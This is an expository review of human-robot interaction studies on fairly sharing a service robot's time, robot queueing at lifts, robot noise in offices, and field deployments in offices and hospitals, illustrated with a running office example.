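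The equal round always came first, so boredom or fatigue might explain part of the drop. They probably don't explain most of it, because ratings also fell within a round once Nao began to favour somebody. When the favouritism came in the first minute, the average rating fell from 2.88 near the start to 1.92 halfway through. It rose to 2.22 after a minute of equal help, but the increase was not significant.

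Equal help in the second minute didn't remove the lead that one player had gained in the first. Similarly, if an office robot served Maya all week and then treated her and Chen equally from Monday, Maya would keep her lead. A rule that counts past turns would give Chen priority until he caught up. However, Claure and colleagues used a robot as the rival to keep the sessions consistent, so they couldn't observe how people react when the robot favours a human colleague.

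### Ability, preference and overall fairness

*Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with three separate ratings of fairness, where the studies above used only one. In a virtual bakery, a simulated robot gave each of two teammates one of two types of cookie to decorate. Participants rated how fair the robot had been in letting both people do what they were best at, in letting them do what they preferred, and overall.

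Participants met a person they believed would be their teammate, working from the next room. The teammate was actually a software agent whose abilities and preferences the researchers had chosen to suit each participant. The researchers told participants this at the end. The deception let the researchers control what kind of team each participant joined, but it also meant that no other person gained or lost from the robot's choices.

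They compared three algorithms. The Efficient algorithm gave work to whoever was better at it. The Fair algorithm tried to equalise two totals between the teammates, one that weighted each person's work by ability and one that weighted it by preference. The Fair-Efficient algorithm gave efficiency a weight of 0.7 and equity a weight of 0.3. Equity here means that both people have the same ratio of

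(work received, weighted by how much they like it) ÷ (their total ability).

Someone with twice the ability should therefore get twice as much of the work they like. Six people compared the first two algorithms, and seven others compared Efficient with Fair-Efficient. The table shows average ratings out of 7.

| Measure | Efficient (first study) | Fair | Efficient (second study) | Fair-Efficient |
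|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies completed by the team | 24.55 | 19.23 | 16.30 | 14.45 |
| Fair by ability | 4.00 | 3.67 | 5.57 | 5.14 |
| Fair by preference | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.71 | 5.14 |
| Fair overall | 2.67 | 3.33 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Chang and colleagues ran no statistical tests on such small groups. The Fair algorithm's failure is still informative, because participants gave the algorithm an overall rating of 3.33, while the formula had predicted 7. In their comments, participants also judged the robot by how difficult the jobs were, a factor the formula left out.

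In the second study, the participant was always the more capable teammate, and on average participants preferred the type of cookie they were slower at. The Efficient algorithm never gave them their preferred type. Fair-Efficient gave it to them in about 3.6 of the eight rounds, and their rating for preference rose sharply, but the overall rating hardly changed. When the researchers asked four of the participants which robot they would work with again, they split evenly.

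Some of the improvement between the studies may have come from telling participants, in the second study, what each robot took into account. The overall rating for Efficient rose from 2.67 to 4.86 even though that robot's objective was the same. The teams also differed, so this is only a guess. Chang and colleagues cite the Tetris study in support of their compromise, but they describe its guaranteed minimums as upper limits. They leave open whether the less capable teammate would also find it fair to reward ability.

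### Who should assign the work

A person, rather than an algorithm, could divide up the robot's time. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues tested this in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015) with 24 people who assembled a Lego model. A robot could fetch kits of parts but not build anything, and an experimenter played a human assistant who could do both. Each participant assigned everyone's tasks under one arrangement, chose only their own tasks while the robot assigned the rest under another, and left all the assignments to the robot under a third.

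Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it made all the assignments, although the researchers had expected them to like partial control best. The robot also assigned the tasks faster, taking 30 seconds compared with an average of 315 for participants. The team then finished the model in 520 seconds under the robot's plan and 582 under the participants' plans. One participant disliked giving up control and found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers", while another was glad that the leader's ego could no longer influence the schedule.

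After the experiment, Gombolay and colleagues counted the trials in which the robot fetched more kits for the assistant than for the participant. There were 6 of 24 in one arrangement and 20 of 24 in another. They conclude that participants who could assign the robot's work tended to monopolise its time. This would make sense if the 6 trials came from participants' own plans, but the paper attributes them to the robot's plans, which would imply the opposite. This is probably a wording error. The printed test statistic doesn't match the counts either, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

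Selfishness is only one possible explanation. Participants also gave themselves about 11% or 12% more work than the robot would have given them, and somebody who builds more needs more kits. The researchers add that participants may not have known how to make the best use of a robot. The pattern disappeared in a second experiment, in which a human did the fetching. The assistant received more kits than the participant in 12 of 24 trials, whether the participant or the fetcher made the assignments. People may hold back because they expect a human to object to running back and forth for one person.

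In an office, this is a reason not to let a frequent user of the robot rank everyone's errands. The preference for letting the robot decide may carry over less well. Everyone in the experiment wanted the same model finished quickly, so a better plan helped them all, but Maya and Chen want different things.

### Equal in what?

Even if everyone agrees that Maya and Chen should get equal shares of the robot's help, they still have to decide what to make equal. Suppose the robot has 120 minutes for them. Fetching a printout takes the robot 4 minutes and saves Maya a 4-minute walk. Fetching a parcel takes it 20 minutes and saves Chen a 10-minute walk.

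| What is equal | Printouts | Parcels | Robot minutes (Maya, Chen) | Walking minutes saved (Maya, Chen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot time | 15 | 3 | 60, 60 | 60, 30 |
| Number of errands | 5 | 5 | 20, 100 | 20, 50 |
| Benefit | 10 | 4 | 40, 80 | 40, 40 |

Equal waiting is different again, because it depends on the order in which the robot serves people. If Maya and Chen each send one request at the same moment every morning, Chen waits 4 minutes when Maya goes first, and Maya waits 20 minutes when Chen goes first. Their average waits are equal only if Maya goes first on five mornings out of six. Chen would get as many errands done as Maya, but he might well object to going second so often.

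*Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (Habibian and Losey, 2022) comes closest to comparing kinds of equality. Fifty people watched videos of robot teams online and chose which teams they would rather join. In a cooking game, 77% of choices favoured teams that gave every member the same number of jobs. In a chase game, only 47% favoured teams whose members all travelled the same distance. This may be because numbers of jobs are easier to see than distances, but the games also differed in other ways.

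Eleven people then cleared tennis balls from a table with two robot arms, and they preferred the fair team under both definitions. However, the fair team assigned them one ball instead of two, or the nearest ball instead of the farthest, so they may just have preferred less work. The robots were teammates, so nobody competed with another person for a robot's help.

People may also care less about exact equality than about getting enough. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), participants judged whether the bundle of goods they received was fair. They were significantly less likely to accept the smallest kind of bundle, but there were no clear differences among the others. Their answers fitted well with a threshold called the *maximin share*, which is the most a person could be sure of getting if they divided the goods into bundles themselves and then received the worst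 one. The Tetris results look similar, since weak players' trust was about the same with minimums of 33% and 50% and lower with 25%. These results give some support to guaranteeing everyone a minimum amount of the robot's time and letting the scheduler use the rest freely. This rule is less strict than max-min and easier to explain than a Nash product.

The reason for a difference also affects whether people think it is fair. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), 85 people judged imaginary medical AI models that served different groups of patients. Participants preferred equal outcomes when the models performed equally well for each group or when they had no information about performance. When performance differed, they thought it fairer to preserve the difference, especially if it was consistent with the amount of training data for each group. Chen might likewise accept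 the robot running fewer errands for him if he knew that Maya's were urgent, but not if her desk was simply nearer the robot.

None of these studies asked people sharing a robot to choose between equal minutes of help, equal waiting, equal benefit and service by need. An office could start with the number of errands and the longest wait because colleagues can easily check both, but that reason is mostly practical.

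### Skill in a game and need in an office

A Tetris player who gets fewer turns can take consolation in the better player raising the team's score. People who share a robot for errands seldom have that consolation. Maya isn't better than Chen at receiving deliveries, and he gains nothing from her printout unless they are working on the same project. People may therefore be less tolerant of unequal shares in an office than in a cooperative game. Or they may be more tolerant, because they use the robot for a few minutes a day and can do something else while they wait.

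The people who most need help are often the less skilled ones. The Tetris program gives extra turns to whoever does most with them, whereas a colleague who can't carry a tray should get more help because she can do less without it. The sharing experiments did not vary need in this way.

An office that copied the Tetris program would also need a measure to replace the game score. It could use errands completed per minute of robot time, which the robot already records, but this would favour short errands, as CoBot's scheduler does, and would include the time people take to unload the robot. If a colleague with limited use of her hands needed three minutes to unload it, the robot would complete fewer errands per minute when helping her, and the program would learn to give her little more than the guaranteed minimum.

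## Experiments on noise, lifts and corridors

In the games and building tasks, everyone had some claim on the robot's help. A person who meets a delivery robot at a small lift has asked it for nothing, but may still have to wait while it uses the lift. *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) examined this situation in an online study of 335 people.

Participants watched first-person videos and imagined that they lived in a high-rise building, were short of time and were carrying heavy shopping. The lift had room for either them or the robot, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall that was delivering food. Some participants read that the robot would give priority to humans, and others read that it would not always do so. The robot then either asked, "Would you please let me go first?" or ordered, "Let me go first!" In both cases it added that the food was getting cold. It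 then either entered the lift or waited for the next ride. Participants who let the robot go first had to wait 30 seconds in front of their screens.

Before they saw what the robot did, participants said whether they would let it go first. They had already had the same encounter once with a robot that said nothing.

| What people expected | Request | What the robot did | Would let it go first (silent robot) | Would let it go first (after the request) |
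|---|---|---|---|---|
| it goes first | polite | entered | 48% | 83% |
| it goes first | command | entered | 40% | 65% |
| it waits | polite | waited | 38% | 68% |
| it waits | polite | entered | 34% | 62% |
| it waits | command | waited | 34% | 50% |
| it waits | command | entered | 34% | 56% |

The increase was significant in every group except the fifth. But the silent encounter always came first. The robot also gave its reason only when it spoke, so the reason may have mattered more than the request.

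Politeness probably made the robot more effective, although Babel and colleagues conclude that it did not. The polite request did better than the command in all three comparisons, but none of the differences was significant by itself. Averaged over the groups, about 71% of people gave way to the polite robot and 57% to the commanding one. With more than 160 people in each condition, chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

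### Giving way and approving

Whether people gave way to the robot is separate from what they thought of it. *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) defines compliance as a positive response to a system's request or recommendation. Someone can comply because the robot is right, because they don't want to spend 30 seconds arguing, or because the robot is heavy and already moving.

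In the lift study, people accepted and trusted the robot more when it asked politely than when it gave an order. The order also provoked more *reactance*, which is anger or resistance when people feel their freedom to choose is threatened. People also accepted and trusted the robot less when it entered first than when it waited, whether it had asked politely or given an order.

People who had been told that the robot would wait and then saw it enter were sharply split, which the average doesn't show. After a polite request, those who had been willing to let it go first gave it an average acceptance score of 0.42. Those who had wanted the lift themselves gave it −1.20, and their reactance was more than twice as high. An office that counted only how often the robot got through would miss the second group's reaction.

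Babel and colleagues attribute part of the lower acceptance to violated expectations. They compared two groups who both expected the robot to wait. The robot waited for one group but entered the lift in the other. The second group therefore lost the lift as well as having its expectation violated, and the comparison can't separate the effects of each. A better test would compare people who lost the lift after a warning with people who lost it without one.

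Compliance was highest, at 83%, among people who expected an assertive robot and heard a polite request. Babel and colleagues suggest that robots might work better if people saw them as equals. The figure is weak evidence for this because it was not significantly higher than the 68% in one of the groups that expected a submissive robot. The text had also described the assertive robot as "programmed to behave in a dominant manner", so people may have let it pass because they didn't expect to win. The researchers measured acceptance, politeness, trust, power and reactance, but did not ask whether the robot deserved to go first.

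### Asking twice, and asking again

In an earlier virtual-reality experiment, the same research group had 57 people, mostly students, sort dishes in a simulated kitchen before guests arrived. A humanoid robot came in to clean the floor and needed them to step aside. It could appeal politely, mention the benefit (a clean kitchen) or give a command. The robot used a different sequence of two of these requests with each of six groups, making the second only if the first failed. A seventh group heard only that the robot would like to continue cleaning.

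About half of the participants stepped aside, and the rate did not differ significantly between the sequences. With about eight people per group, only a very large difference would have been significant. In the first encounter, though, people gave lower acceptance and trust ratings to sequences that began with a command. That difference had disappeared by the second encounter, perhaps because people had got used to the robot.

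The interviews show why compliance is a poor measure of fairness. When asked whose task mattered more, 61% of interviewees said their own and 12% said the robot's. One participant had stepped aside because she expected the robot to keep pestering her, which counts as a success if the measure is compliance.

In the group's repeated-contact study, 103 people dealt with a household robot online, in six trials over two sessions. The robot appealed, commanded or made its request sound small, and it thanked some participants for giving way. Participants complied most when the robot made its request sound small and then thanked them. This was also the only approach for which they said they would comply with the robot about as often as with a member of their household. Participants came to see the robot as more trustworthy over time.

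An office should be careful with that technique. "This will only take a moment" may be true of each trip past Dara's door, but the moments add up, just as Chen's daily two-minute detours do.

### Customers and passers-by

A delivery robot that lets a passer-by take the lift first keeps its customer waiting longer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, Robot! Don’t Cut in Line*, asked 30 people in South Korea to judge the same behaviour from both sides. As passers-by, they met a knee-high delivery robot at a real lift that had room for only the person or the robot. As customers, they sat in an office and followed a delivery on a phone app.

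A researcher steered the robot through three behaviours at the lift. The robot either cut in ahead of a participant who had arrived first, yielded by letting a participant who arrived later board first, or boarded in order of arrival. Customers either saw one of these on video from the robot's viewpoint or saw only a progress display. All ratings are out of 7, and higher is better.

| Rating | Cut in | Yielded | Order of arrival | Progress display only |
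|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passers-by: speed | 3.07 | 4.94 | 5.51 | not tested |
| Passers-by: acceptance | 4.10 | 5.20 | 5.31 | not tested |
| Customers: speed | 5.74 | 5.26 | 5.43 | 4.40 |
| Customers: acceptance | 5.69 | 5.59 | 5.79 | 6.23 |
| Customers: service | 5.81 | 5.78 | 5.93 | 5.20 |

Passers-by rated cutting in significantly worse than either alternative on every measure, including how sociable the robot seemed. Customers' ratings did not differ significantly among the three behaviours, which suggests that customers hardly cared. Their ratings therefore don't support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that both groups expect robots not to cut in.

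The customers may have hardly cared because yielding didn't delay them. Every video lasted 35 seconds, whatever the robot did. In a real building, a robot that yielded would have to wait for the lift to come back. The study therefore does not show how much delay a customer would accept for a stranger's convenience, which is the question Chen faces when the robot waits for Dara.

The passers-by also never faced the hardest case, in which the robot arrives first and takes its turn. In the order-of-arrival condition, the participant always arrived first, so both of the well-liked behaviours put the participant in the lift first. Kim and colleagues infer that passers-by did not need the robot to yield and wanted it only to respect the queue, but showing this would have required testing the hardest case. People might accept the robot taking its turn as fair, or they might dislike it going ahead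 of them even when it arrived first.

Customers did respond to information about the delivery. It felt faster to them when they could see what the robot was doing than when they saw only a progress display, although the wait was the same. Participants also charted their feelings during a delivery, and in 49 of 90 charts the low point came while the robot was on its way. They worried about whether it could navigate the building. Acceptance was highest for the progress display, but no two conditions differed significantly on that measure. A live picture would reassure Chen, but it would also show him everyone in the corridor, and a line of text such as "waiting for the lift" might reassure him nearly as well.

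### The person behind the robot

Passers-by may be more willing to go ahead of a robot because they can't see its customer. Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Human Behind the Robot* that pushing in front of a robot that holds somebody's place in a queue is much like pushing in front of that person. Their survey described several conflicts to 86 people, who gave the robot more priority when they could see that it represented a human.

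Evidence on the effect of urgency is mixed. In one study, people were reluctant to help a robot even when its task was more urgent than theirs. In a simulation, people who had been told that approaching robots were on urgent jobs stepped aside, even though this hurt their own performance.

Babel, Hock and their co-authors acknowledge that if a robot takes on its owner's standing, people may object to queuing behind a rich, healthy person's robot but not behind one that shops for a disabled person. In an office, a label with the customer's name could lead people to give way according to rank again. A label that gave the reason for the trip but not the name would avoid some of this.

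### How loud a robot is at work

An observer can count how often people let the robot enter a lift first, because anyone can refuse by stepping in ahead of it. Noise reaches Dara's desk whether or not she agrees to it, so an observer would see only whether she complains, not whether she complied.

*Music Mode* (Cuan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) reports sound levels from working offices. Between 2021 and 2023, more than 100 robots wiped tables and sorted rubbish in Alphabet's buildings in Mountain View, California. Background noise in the rooms, which included keyboards, quiet conversation and kitchen sounds, measured 55 to 65 decibels. The researchers programmed the robots to play music as they moved, with strings for the wheels and a piano for the elbow. The speaker's volume ranged from 65 decibels, which was hard to hear over the robot's own motors, to 80, which people could hear from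 about ten yards away.

Eighteen employees watched a robot from ten feet away in a quiet corner of the office. They saw it dance, drive and wipe a table with the music, with only its natural sounds, and with a louder, composed version of mechanical noise. On a standard questionnaire about robots, the music averaged 3.86 out of 5, the natural sounds 2.97 and the mechanical version 2.59. People also said they would feel more comfortable around the robot with the music than with only its natural sounds.

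These people had volunteered to watch a robot and had nothing else to do. On average, they also considered themselves musical. Someone trying to write a report might prefer the duller sound because it is easier to ignore. Cuan and colleagues also collected comments from passers-by while the robots were working, and judged six of the first 13 positive, five neutral and two negative. But the robots' operators turned the music on only once a week, and they recorded only comments that passers-by volunteered, so the count leaves out anyone who was annoyed but said nothing.

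The choice of robot may matter more than any music. In *Auditory Localization and Assessment of Consequential Robot Sounds* (2025), 24 people in virtual reality heard three robots, and the type of robot had a very large effect on how annoying they found the sound. They rated the HSR less annoying and more trustworthy than the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, and the Go1, a four-legged one. According to *Sound Matters* (2024), the Turtlebot makes a continuous high-pitched sound and the Go1 makes a rhythmic sound like repeated impacts. A manager who leases a quieter robot can prevent some conflicts that scheduling could not resolve.

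Silence also has a drawback, since the sound of a robot lets people know that it is coming. *Exploring Consequential Robot Sound* (2021) cites earlier work in which added sound made a robot easier to notice and locate but also more annoying. In a corridor, the sound helps the person walking but bothers the person sitting behind a door, and averaging their ratings would hide that conflict. A light on the floor ahead of the robot could warn the walker without disturbing Dara, though it wouldn't help someone who can't see it.

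None of these experiments measured concentration. *Minimizing Acoustic Noise* (2025), a paper on quieter walking for four-legged robots, gives impaired concentration in offices as a reason to reduce noise, but only as background to the engineering. People might like a robot's sound and still find it hard to work through. Testing concentration would require people with real work to do and a robot that passed without warning.

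### Why heating is only a partial comparison

Robot noise, like an office's temperature and lighting, affects people who never touched the controls and can't fully escape it. Heating has one setting all day, and people in the same room have to share it, but those who want 20 and 22 degrees can settle on 21. There is no midpoint between a robot passing a door and not passing it, although it can pass at another time.

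Averages also mean different things for temperature and robot noise. Suppose Dara can hear the robot for nine metres on either side of her door and it drives at 0.8 metres per second, the speed in Kim and colleagues' lift study. She then hears each pass for about 23 seconds. Twenty passes a day total seven and a half minutes, less than 2% of an eight-hour day. That adds almost nothing to the average noise level, but 20 interruptions may disturb her a great deal, particularly if she loses her train of thought each time. People who have agreed on a thermostat setting therefore still know little about how many robot trips they will tolerate.

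### Four choices outside Dara's door

At 10:14 the robot has Chen's parcel in its tray, and Dara wants quiet until 10:30. Suppose again that her door is eight minutes into the 20-minute run. If the robot left at once, it would pass her door at 10:22.

If the robot yields by leaving at 10:22 instead, it passes Dara's door at 10:30 and delivers at 10:42. The lift studies support this when the delay matters little to Chen, because the people in the robot's way cared a good deal about being pushed aside. Chen should get a message saying why the robot is waiting. But if a courier collects at 10:40, the robot will be two minutes late, and nothing in the customers' ratings suggests that Chen would mind this less because the robot was courteous.

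A slower robot may be quieter, but Dara hears it for longer: 45 seconds at half speed instead of 23. Doubling the duration of a steady sound doubles its total energy, the same as raising its level by 3 decibels. Halving the speed therefore reduces the total only if it makes the robot more than 3 decibels quieter. Even then, total energy may be the wrong measure, since Dara might prefer one brief rattle to a long hum. The office could find out which she prefers in a minute by driving the robot past her door at both speeds and asking her.

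*ANAVI* (2024) describes software that predicts how loud a robot will be for a listener, using the look of the surroundings and the listener's distance and direction, and then plans a quieter route. CoBot's scheduler lacked this information about the route. With it, the robot could predict that a detour two corridors away would still be audible at Dara's desk, and so not take it.

A quieter route for Dara may be louder for somebody else. If the planner accounts only for the person who complained, it will send the robot past people who haven't complained yet, giving them a reason to complain. It needs to include everyone who can hear the robot, which again means choosing between minimising the total disturbance and minimising the worst individual disturbance.

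The robot could ask Dara. The lift and kitchen robots made their requests aloud, to people who were already dealing with them. Outside Dara's door, a spoken request would cause the interruption the robot was asking about. A silent message on her phone is better, but she may not see it if she is concentrating, and a buzzing phone could disturb her more than the robot.

What the robot asks for also matters. With the courier due at 10:40, it doesn't need all of Dara's quiet time. If it leaves at 10:19, it passes her door at 10:27 and delivers at 10:39. It can therefore ask her to give up only three minutes and explain, without naming anyone, that a colleague's parcel will otherwise miss the courier. It should ask once. A second message might well make Dara more likely to comply, as pestering did in the kitchen, without making her any more willing.

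If the occupant doesn't answer, the robot needs a rule to follow. If her authority over her room extends to noise, the robot would have to wait, though the manager's policy may allow it to proceed. The robot shouldn't treat a missing reply as consent, because the people who most need quiet are the least likely to be looking at their phones.

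## What happened when robots worked in offices and hospitals

Most participants in the lift and noise experiments met a robot once or a few times and had no errand of their own at stake. Researchers who study a robot in a working building have less control over who meets it and when, but they can see how people treat it after repeated visits and when nobody has asked them for a rating.

In *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*, Veloso, Biswas and colleagues made one of the CoBot robots available on the upper four floors of an office building for two hours every weekday for two weeks. More than 100 occupants registered, and the robot completed 140 errands and drove 8.7 km. The occupants chose the errands themselves, unlike in Coltin and colleagues' test.

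| Errand | Requests | Between floors |
|---|---|---|
| Speak a message at a room | 56 | 20 |
| Go to a room | 52 | 22 |
| Carry an object | 29 | 22 |
| Escort a visitor | 3 | 2 |

People used the robot to carry printouts, snacks and money they owed, but they most often asked it to deliver a spoken message, such as a greeting to a friend or a reminder of a meeting. The robot went to the recipient's door, asked whether they were ready to hear a message from the sender, spoke it and offered to repeat it. These errands, 40% of the total, interrupted people who hadn't asked for the robot. Many recipients probably enjoyed this in the first two weeks. If Chen sent Dara a reminder at 10:15, though, delivering it would disturb her quiet whatever route the robot took.

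### Help from people who asked for nothing

CoBot has no arms, so it depends on people to load it, unload it and work the lift. The 140 errands took 9 hours and 13 minutes. The robot spent 1 hour and 18 minutes waiting for help from requesters or the occupants of the rooms it visited, 1 hour and 2 minutes waiting for help with the lift, and 36 minutes waiting for people to move out of its way. Together these waits took up nearly a third of the total time.

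To ride between floors, the robot could need people to press the call button, tell it which lift was coming, hold the door, press the button for the right floor and say when the lift had reached it. Veloso and colleagues consider this help a small imposition because the helpers are taking the lift anyway. That is fair for pressing a button, but holding the door delays everyone inside. If four passengers lose 15 seconds each, delivering Chen's parcel has taken a minute of other people's time. The published times cover only the robot's waiting, so they don't show how long people spent helping or how many walked past.

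Help usually came quickly. The wait at the lift averaged just under a minute per errand between floors. If nobody had helped after five minutes, the robot emailed the research team, whereas an ordinary office would have to provide its own backup. Veloso and colleagues think people help so that the robot will be free to do things for them too. But people who had never booked the robot also helped, and unless they were planning to book it later, politeness or curiosity seems a better explanation. In the first days, some occupants were curious enough to follow the robot around to see how it worked.

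The deployment offers less evidence about competing requests. The robot was busy for under half of the 20 or so hours when people could use it, so serious clashes were probably rare. When the scheduler couldn't fit a request in, it refused and proposed other times. The paper doesn't report how often this happened or how many people accepted another time. Those figures would have shown directly how colleagues respond when somebody else has the robot.

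CoBot's route planner, a separate program from its scheduler, did take account of people along the way. It gave each stretch of corridor a weight and favored routes with a low total. A programmer could lower the weight where occupants enjoyed watching the robot go by. Raising the weight outside Dara's door would steer the robot away from her, but the published weights don't vary with the time of day, so the robot would keep taking the detour after 10:30.

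### One intended user, many others nearby

Even when a robot is built for one person, others may have to accommodate it. In *Fetch-and-carry with CERO*, Hüttenrauch and Eklundh (2002) followed an office robot for three months as it carried light objects for a person with impaired movement. They came to question whether a service robot is a purely personal device, because this one had to fit into a whole workgroup. *Social and collaborative aspects of interaction with a service robot*, a paper on the same kind of robot, similarly concludes that designers who consider only the main user will get an unsatisfactory result.

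According to the doctoral thesis *From HCI to HRI*, the robot CERO made carrying things easier for its user and increased the user's independence. Because bystanders also tried to interact with it, the researchers ran an experiment in which CERO approached people and asked them for a cup of coffee. Whether people helped depended significantly on how busy they were.

This is a reason to be cautious about CoBot's short waits. An average over two weeks can hide long waits at the busiest times, when people have the least attention to spare for a robot and the errands may matter most. The same evidence also suggests that people who look free, such as a receptionist, will do most of the helping, whether or not they ever use the robot.

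CERO's user was in much the same position as Maya when she can't carry a tray. If a colleague still has to put Maya's lunch on the robot, she depends on that person as before but no longer has to ask, which might be a great relief. But her colleagues may not know whose lunch it is, and might refuse a robot when they would gladly have helped her. The trial had only one intended user, so it can't show how a workgroup would divide the robot between that user and others who merely find it convenient.

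### The same robot on two kinds of ward

In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) describe an ethnographic study, which observes people in their ordinary surroundings, of a hospital with an autonomous delivery robot. People in the medical units reacted to the robot very differently from those in the post-partum units, where mothers stay after giving birth.

The robot was a TUG, a box-like machine that finds its own way through corridors and lifts and announces its deliveries. *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post that reproduces a New Scientist article on the study, quotes a post-natal worker who called the robot "my buddy". Staff on the oncology ward, one of the medical units, found it extremely annoying, and some kicked it.

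Mutlu and Forlizzi attribute the resistance in the medical units to workflow. Staff had little tolerance for interruptions, and using the robot seemed to burden them more than it helped. The corridors were also busy and cluttered, which made the robot break down more often. When it got stuck, it obstructed the corridor, and whoever was passing had to deal with it.

The number of interruptions probably doesn't explain the difference by itself. *Robot, Uninterrupted* (Matsumoto, Ghosh and colleagues) reports that emergency department staff are interrupted as often as once every six minutes. If oncology were similar, one robot announcement an hour would raise the total from ten interruptions an hour to eleven. On a calm ward, it might raise the total from two to three. That is a much larger proportional increase, yet the calmer ward liked the robot. What people are doing when they are interrupted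 seems to matter more. TUG couldn't tell a good moment from a bad one, and an announcement that is harmless while somebody folds sheets can be maddening while they are dealing with a very sick patient.

The wards also differed in who did the manual work that the robot required. TUG came on a fixed timetable, and somebody had to load the linen. *A robot as a co-worker?*, Boinot's summary of the study, says that the post-natal unit had a support worker who did not have to move patients and was always there to do this. For that person, loading was part of the job. On a ward without such a worker, each arrival takes somebody away from other work, and the walk it saves may be that of laundry or supply staff whom that person never sees.

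The same robot served both kinds of ward, so its design alone can't explain why one group liked it and the other didn't. This makes the study more informative than a report from a single ward. But the wards differed in their patients, emergencies, staffing and corridors, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. A hospital could find out more by changing one thing at a time, such as giving oncology a regular loader for a month and then silencing the announcements.

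Aethon, TUG's manufacturer, used the findings to improve the robot, according to *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Boinot concludes more broadly that hospitals should fit a robot to the working culture of each unit. An office could easily do this by having the robot speak in the kitchen and send silent messages in Dara's corridor.

### Kitchen staff and porters in a hospital basement

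The conflict between those who benefited and those who bore the burden was sharper at a medium-sized Danish hospital. In 2016 the hospital installed mobile robots to tow heavy carts of cutlery through its basement so that the kitchen staff wouldn't have to. Four years later, a researcher interviewed 26 employees, 16 of them kitchen staff, watched two robots at work and had the kitchen staff show her their routines (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021, *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*).

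Porters drove trucks through the same narrow corridors as the robots. The robots moved slowly for safety, often down the middle, and stopped when anything came too close. The porters couldn't easily get past and gained nothing in return. Some turned the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them.

The kitchen staff then became frustrated with the porters as well as the robots. They could follow a robot's position on a tablet, but when it stopped, they couldn't tell whether it had a technical fault or somebody had interfered with it. Eight of the 16 people interviewed chose to go back to pulling some of the carts themselves, although the hospital still had an automated service meant to relieve them of that work.

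A short experiment would have missed most of this. A participant who dislikes a robot in a laboratory can give it a low rating or refuse to step aside, but is unlikely to fill it with leftovers while a researcher watches. People answering an online questionnaire have no reason to develop a workaround. Usage records can also be misleading. If Chen stops booking the office robot because it keeps arriving late, the records will show fewer bookings, and a manager might conclude that Chen has nothing to send.

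The hospital had tried to use traffic rules to prevent conflicts. It divided the corridors into one lane for pedestrians and cyclists and another for trucks, but never formally assigned the robots to either. The hospital and the robots' developers then marked robot lanes at the junctions. The robots often left their lanes to avoid people, trucks and boxes on the floor, so the markings mainly raised expectations that the robots couldn't meet. Posting quiet hours until 10:30 outside Dara's door would also raise expectations the robot couldn't meet if it sometimes detoured past her to avoid an obstacle.

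Tornbjerg and Kanstrup suggest that a pilot might have exposed these problems before the full installation. The pilot would have needed to include the porters, who had the most to lose but weren't among the intended users. The hospital might also have let the porters use the robots. The porters gave up time every day and received nothing for it, unlike people who lose a bid under karma.

The study doesn't count the acts of sabotage or compare the carts' delivery times before and after the robots arrived. It therefore can't show how many failures the porters caused, or whether the hospital would have been better off without robots. It does give a reason to doubt that people always get used to a shared robot, since the porters had had four years to do so.

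### Favouritism without a shortage

People can feel unfairly treated even when everyone gets what they ordered. In *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent*, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2012) studied Snackbot, a talking robot that delivered snacks on one floor of an American university building. The study ran from February to June 2011 with 21 employees, including graduate students. They ordered on a website before noon, and the robot delivered between 2:30 and 4 p.m. on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. A hidden operator chose the robot's lines from a script and steered it when necessary.

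The robot couldn't visit all 21 people in one afternoon, so the researchers limited each person to two months of service. Participants had little to compete for during those two months. They placed 261 orders, and anyone who was out got their snack in a paper bag on their door.

In one corridor, five neighbours noticed that the robot visited the same woman first. They joked that it liked her best and was flirting with her. When it said her name at the wrong door, they took the error as proof that it had a crush on her. They also thought it talked to her most, but the recordings showed it spoke about as many words to her as to the others.

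Much of this was playful, and one of the neighbours who told the story also guessed that the sequence might be numerical or alphabetical. But the woman they teased felt "a little jealous" when the robot praised another employee for always being in her office and said it would miss her. The robot made such personal remarks to half of the participants, based on their past orders and encounters.

These comparisons concerned the order of visits and a few friendly sentences, neither of which delayed anybody's work. A robot that decided whose parcel reached the courier in time would give people more to resent, though we can't tell from the study how much more. An office could avoid some of the trouble by starting the robot's regular round in a different place each day, or by dropping the compliments. It could also post the reason for a fixed order, since people in the experiments on delay were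 more tolerant when they were given a reason. Snackbot's customers were given no reason for the visiting order, so they made one up.

### What colleagues learn from each other

Snackbot talked to people at their doors, where others could hear. This let officemates influence how people treated the robot, which can't happen when someone is tested alone in a laboratory. One woman used to take her snack before the robot had finished speaking and tell it to go away. She became politer after hearing a colleague say goodbye to it nicely. Another participant told the robot that it probably didn't make its own choices, and an officemate accused the participant of hurting its feelings. The participant apologised to the robot on its next visit.

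Lee and colleagues also report that, over time, people smiled more and fewer took a snack before the robot invited them to. The paper's averages show the opposite for both, perhaps because somebody swapped the labels for the earlier and later visits. The interviews are better evidence that people copied each other's manners.

Participants said their initial excitement wore off after two or three visits. Some then made the deliveries part of their weekly routine. One left a meeting with the boss on hearing the robot in the corridor, so the delivery interrupted the boss too. In the corridor with the five neighbours, people who had mostly kept to themselves began to come out and chat on what they called "Snackbot days". But five of the 21 participants thought talking to the robot was pointless, and everyone thought it should check whether a person was busy before starting a conversation.

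In a shared laboratory, colleagues started answering the robot on behalf of people who were out. To amuse each other, they imitated the absent person's manner, and one tried an Australian accent. This would be a problem for a robot that has to know who is speaking, because somebody could collect Chen's parcel, spend his tokens or tell the robot that Dara no longer needs quiet. A strict identity check would prevent this, but it would also stop Omar from taking in a delivery for Chen while Chen is at lunch.

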